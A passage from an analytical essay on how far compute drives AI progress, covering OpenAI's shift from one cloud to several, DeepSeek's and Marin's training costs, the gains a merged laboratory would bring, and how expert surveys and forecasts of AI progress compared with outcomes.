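These percentages come from a model of the hardware. In the real experiments, which used thousands of chips, the networks learned about as well as in ordinary training. If that holds at larger scale, the biggest clusters may gain the most from loose connections, because they have the most failures.

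Large companies have also trained one model at several sites connected by their own fast networks. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, in more than one data centre. A leading training run therefore doesn't have to fit in one building, but so far it has needed a network that few organisations can afford.

### From one cloud to several

OpenAI's dependence on a single supplier lasted about five years. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a venture with Oracle and SoftBank to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. That October, the chipmaker AMD agreed to supply hundreds of thousands of chips, which together would use about six gigawatts of power. Goldman reports that by November OpenAI had committed around $1.4 trillion to computing capacity while earning about $13 billion a year.

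OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft on 28 October. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and in return OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

In a joint statement with Microsoft the following February, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that it could buy computing elsewhere and had a new partnership with Amazon. Azure was still the only cloud that could host the basic service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. That restriction ended on 27 April, when OpenAI (2026) announced that it could offer all its products through any cloud provider, though they would normally appear first on Azure. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology would still run until 2032 but was no longer exclusive.

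By then, OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud services, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). Microsoft was also becoming a competitor. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes Microsoft's plan to build its own advanced models. OpenAI still brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

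The 2019 argument was therefore right that each large training run needs a single platform, but it was wrong if it meant that the company needs a single supplier. OpenAI's models have kept improving since it began spreading its computing across several clouds. Using several suppliers means its engineers have to adapt their software to different chips and networks, but OpenAI wants more capacity than it has been able to get from Microsoft alone, so the extra work is probably worth it. The exclusive deal of 2019 is easier to explain by OpenAI's need for money and Microsoft's willingness to build it a custom machine than by a technical need for one supplier.

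### Ideas from other laboratories

Karen Hao spent time at OpenAI for her MIT Technology Review report, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020). She wrote that most of OpenAI's breakthroughs had come from applying far more compute to techniques that other laboratories had invented. She placed OpenAI among those who thought AGI was mainly a matter of scaling up and combining existing methods. Citing the same report, VentureBeat (2020) adds that OpenAI had a team called Foresight, which tested how much it could improve AI systems by giving them more data and compute.

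GPT-2 fits Hao's description well, since its network was a Transformer, a design from Google. OpenAI Five fits less well because, although its type of network dated from the 1990s, OpenAI had developed the learning algorithm itself, and Rapid was new. The robot hand depended on a new way of varying the simulations. Hao was right about where the most important idea came from, but she gives too little credit to the methods OpenAI invented to use its computers.

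Her report supports a division of labour in which many laboratories have ideas and a few organisations scale up the best ones. This works only if the laboratories publish. Google published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI could build on it within a year. Companies now keep more of their methods secret, which gives a large laboratory a stronger reason to do its own basic research and makes researchers across the field more likely to repeat each other's work.

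### Strong models from smaller budgets

The Chinese company DeepSeek challenged the idea that only a very rich organisation can build a strong model. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, which did about as well as the best American models on many tests. DeepSeek's technical report gave this cost for the training run:

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 an hour ≈ $5.6 million

The price per hour was an assumed rental rate. DeepSeek stated that the total excluded earlier research and experiments, which can cost more than the final run. The total also left out salaries and the cost of owning the computers. The run used 2,048 GPUs, which would have cost about $60 million to buy at a rough price of $30,000 each. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version trained to reason at length. DeepSeek later put the cost of that extra training at $294,000, excluding the cost of training the model R1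 started from.

Even with these costs added, DeepSeek spent far less than the leading American companies. Part of the explanation is that it came later. V3 used around 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then over 21 months it should fall by a factor of

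2^(21 ÷ 8.4) ≈ 5.7

DeepSeek V3 therefore cost about what the general trend would predict for a model at GPT-4's level. It was better than the original GPT-4, so its cost was somewhat below the trend for its capability.

DeepSeek's researchers and engineers also worked closely together, as Brockman recommended. American export rules had limited the company to chips with slower connections between them, so its staff designed the neural network, the training software and the communication between chips together to reduce the effect of the slower connections. DeepSeek's success is evidence that such cooperation helps and that a massive budget isn't needed at every stage.

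Marin has an even smaller organisation. In August 2026 its staff began training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token, on 18 trillion tokens. This takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, as much as Google used for PaLM in 2022, so ten people can now manage a computation that only a few companies could have attempted four years ago. The team published a forecast of the result before the run finished. A similar forecast for an earlier model with 129 billion parameters was accurate to within 1%.

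Marin's developers could not have paid for the training run themselves. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits a gift of computing from the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori. The run is also about 200 times smaller than Grok 4's. A small organisation can repeat what the leading developers did a few years earlier, but to match their latest runs it would need thousands of times more money than most research groups have.

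### What a merger would gain

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have separately built leading models, and the best models that anyone can download are some months behind. The field clearly does not need a single organisation. A supporter of Brockman's argument could still say that a single project would have produced these models sooner.

Suppose three equal laboratories had combined all their chips for one training run. They would have had three times the compute. When compute grows fivefold a year, an increase of that size is worth

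ln 3 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.7 years

or about eight months. By OpenAI's 2020 formula, tripling the compute lowers the loss by 5%. The merged laboratory would also avoid doing the same experiments three times.

But a merged organisation would probably try fewer approaches. With several companies, one company's mistake does not hold back the others, and they can copy its successes, as they did with reasoning models. It is hard to say whether these benefits outweigh the eight months a merger would save, but that saving is too small to make a merger essential.

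Brockman's other reason for bringing projects together was safety, for which an eight-month lead could matter more. A project that far ahead could use the time for testing and precautions without falling behind, whereas laboratories at the same level have to worry that a rival will release its model first.

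## What researchers and forecasters expected, and how they did

People who train neural networks learn things that are rarely published, such as which large runs failed, so their opinions on the 2019 argument can add information that trend lines and experiments leave out. But the opinions of a thousand experts who have read the same papers are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent measurements, and many of these experts have a stake in the answer.

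### Opinion when Microsoft invested

In January 2020 Kahn reported that few researchers outside OpenAI shared its thesis, and that many computer scientists thought AGI was decades away at best. Even the researchers who expected deep learning to be enough disagreed about whether it most needed better algorithms or, as OpenAI thought, larger networks and more data.

OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive. Their estimates differed widely, but half predicted it would arrive within 15 years, or by about 2035, according to Hao. The contrast with outside opinion is weak evidence for either side, because OpenAI attracted people who found its mission believable, and researchers who couldn't afford large training runs had a reason to hope that ideas mattered more than compute.

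An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), asked about methods as well as dates. The median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050. Asked which approaches might contribute most, nearly half of the respondents chose cognitive science and a little over a third chose faster hardware. Few seem to have regarded hardware as the main obstacle, but they could choose several approaches, so the answers don't show that they thought it unimportant.

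### Two people who changed their minds

GPT-3 changed some of these opinions. Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the results of other large language models had suggested that the benefits of scale were starting to fade, and that further growth might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and its results stayed on the predicted curve. It had also learned to do new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, although nobody had designed it to.

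Gwern argues that a small network can lower its loss by memorising, but that this stops working well when the data are varied enough. There are about eight billion ways to pair two five-digit numbers, so a network that stored every sum would need an enormous table, while the rule for addition is short. With enough data and compute, learning the rule becomes the most efficient way to predict the answers. GPT-3 got only about a tenth of five-digit sums right, so it had not reached that point in arithmetic. The explanation makes it plausible that larger models would reach it, but does not indicate when.

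Gwern expected models to keep improving as they grew to trillions of parameters, and this forecast was more accurate than his forecast of how companies would respond. He thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research plans, "much less kick off an 'arms race'", but they did both within about three years.

In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020), Alex Irpan, a researcher who worked on robot learning, published his revised forecasts alongside his old ones. He defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work.

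| Chance of AGI | Date given in 2015 | Date given in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 |

He admitted that the particular years came from a gut feeling, but he gave reasons for the change. In 2015 he had expected a shortage of labelled examples to slow the field, because labelling ten times as many examples takes about ten times as much human work, while a network ten times larger doesn't need ten times as many engineers. But GPT-3 learned from unlabelled text. He also raised his guess for compute's share of progress towards AGI from 50% to 65%. This made AGI seem closer, because customers all over the world pay for better chips, while the supply of ideas depends on a much smaller group of researchers.

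Another of his reasons had little to do with compute. He thought he had underestimated better research tools, whose benefits multiply. Ten improvements of 26% each give

1.26¹⁰ ≈ 10

or as much as one tenfold breakthrough.

Irpan also described how AGI might arrive soon. A model of GPT-3's size or larger would make programmers more productive, businesses would pay for it, and the income would fund larger training runs. He thought this unlikely because so much had to go right, but the industry has since developed much as he described. He was too pessimistic about agents. He expected it to be very hard to give a text predictor goals of its own, but developers have since trained such models to pursue tasks for hours.

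### What the large surveys asked

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at the leading AI conferences the year before. It got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Some respondents answered a question about tasks, and others a question about occupations:

| What machines would be able to do | Even odds by, 2022 survey | Even odds by, 2023 survey |
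|---|---|---|
| Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date forecast for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. The word "occupation" may have led people to picture replacing a whole surgeon or teacher. The change of wording moved the answer much more than a year of rapid progress did.

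The headline dates also depend on statistical choices. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

A 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked about the route to AGI. Of its 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it.

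That result is compatible with an early date. Let s be the chance that scaling current approaches produces AGI by some year, and n the chance that, if it doesn't, new ideas produce it by then. The total chance is

s + (1 − s) × n

Someone who puts s at 20% and n at 50% belongs to the sceptical majority but still gives AGI a 60% chance by that year. Conversely, someone sure that scaling works may expect a late date because chips and power stations take time to build.

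The AAAI question is about whether compute is sufficient, in the first section's terms. A respondent who says no may still think compute is necessary, or even the best use of additional money. Brockman held such a view in 2019, when he asked for "ideas plus scale", and he might well have answered with the 76%.

The question is also ambiguous. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* described it as being about adding computing power and data to current models, which is narrower than scaling up current approaches. By 2025 those approaches included reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Respondents who expected the same future could have given opposite answers because they disagreed about how much new research still counts as "scaling up."

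Who responded also matters here. About 67% of respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Academics have less to gain from a strategy that only large companies can afford, though they are also freer to criticise it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite bias, since surveys of AI researchers may attract those who are optimistic about their field.

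The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts called LEAP, misreported one result as a 23% probability of a "rapid" scenario by 2030. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* explains the correction. The question was what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the closest match, so the 23% was a prediction about the panel's opinions.

### Leading researchers in 2025 and 2026

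Sutskever told Musk in 2017 that fast computers were a necessary ingredient, but he now emphasises ideas. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He doubted that 100 times more scale would transform AI, since the models did well on tests but generalised much worse than people. He argued that good ideas need only moderate compute, noting that the experiments behind the Transformer had used no more than 64 GPUs.

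His new company, Safe Superintelligence, has much less compute than OpenAI, so this view serves his interests, as the older one served OpenAI's. The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether he is right. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell suddenly, which counts against the idea that pretraining could bring little further improvement. But if new methods caused the fall, it supports his call for research.

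Yann LeCun, who left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company that builds models of the physical world, rejects language models as the route to human-level AI. One of his arguments is mathematical. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, an answer of 10,000 tokens would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. But the formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Models that reason at length often detect their errors and go back to fix them, which is how they can write long proofs. The argument therefore fails at least where a model can check its own work.

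LeCun's argument about data has held up better. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the eyes:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

A child takes in roughly as much visual data as the text used to train a large language model, and that data contains a lot about how objects move that few people ever write down. Much of it is repetitive, so the comparison exaggerates how much the child learns from it. Still, success in mathematics and programming is weak evidence that text is enough to learn plumbing or nursing.

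Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a coauthor of OpenAI's 2018 analysis, still puts compute first. In February 2026 he told the same podcast that he held the view he had written down in 2017 as the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". The hypothesis is that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic inputs, including raw compute, the amount and breadth of data, the length of training, and a training goal that keeps working at larger scale. Ten months later his colleague Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent gains. The two views are compatible if the best algorithms are those that let a model use more compute and data, but an investor would draw different conclusions from them about what is scarce.

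A November 2026 report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running project (Smith 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*), was more sceptical. It found that scaling was hitting limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way", according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*. Twelve days after Constantin's article, OpenAI published its record of falling model loss. A lower loss is evidence against a technical limit, but it doesn't show that customers will pay for the next round of data centres.

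### How the forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
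|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

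The researchers in the third row had published at top conferences, as the experts chosen for such surveys usually have, and they answered in December 2024. Their forecast was about 28 years too late, for a result that came less than two years after they answered. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. When Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted it in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

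Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Brockman's hope of a brain-sized network within five years was even more over-optimistic. Pesenti was too pessimistic in believing that no company would pay for much larger experiments.

Some forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, forecasters predicted the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record then stood at 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. By Todd's account, a model reached three hours that same month.

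People who already expected rapid progress did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored predictions about 2025 from 421 volunteers surveyed by the AI Digest. Half of them expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low on a cybersecurity test (62%, against a result of 82%) and too high on a programming test (88%, against 80.9%). Their largest error was on revenue. They expected the three leading companies to reach $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

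Earlier expert forecasts had a mixed record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed 32 milestones from AI Impacts' 2016 survey and judged the experts' overall sense of the pace "just right". The blog Planned Obsolescence found that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Both findings can be true, because an average over tasks as different as writing essays and folding laundry can hide a large error in the forecasts for language tasks.

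Many forecasters are also overconfident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025) points out that the ranges for one question about programming contests were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, whatever happened. People inside AI companies have the same difficulty. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, Stephanie Chan wrote that she was surprised "again and again", however often she updated her predictions.

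Todd's results cover one unusually fast period, and his questions are closely related, so they provide fewer independent tests than there are questions. The claim that nearly everyone expected too little applies to test scores and revenue, but forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

### Why a good forecast doesn't identify the cause

A forecaster can predict next year's scores by extending the trend in past scores, without knowing what drives them. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later, so accuracy in such short-term forecasts is little evidence of where the progress is leading.

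Todd based his 2025 forecast on four sources of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and software that lets models act as agents. All four use compute, but the last three also depended on methods that GPT-2 lacked. A 2022 forecast that scaling up pretraining would bring rapid gains through 2025 would have been right about the gains but partly wrong about their cause, because OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed over most of that time.

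More elaborate forecasts have the same problem. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much effective compute it would take to automate a leading company's programming. Because effective compute combines compute with algorithmic efficiency, a correct forecast would not show which of the two mattered more.

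In November the group moved its forecast earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, AI will become so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They were responding to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast, mostly because of work done by AI. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported similar revisions by other experts. Even if these forecasts prove right, AI could have improved that quickly because of the agents' ideas or because of the extra computers that ran their experiments.

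Forecasters could tell such explanations apart only by making different predictions about a change in the inputs. Suppose scores rise 10 points a year, and one forecaster attributes 8 of those points to compute while another attributes 5. If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same pace, the first would expect scores to rise 2 points a year and the second would expect 5.
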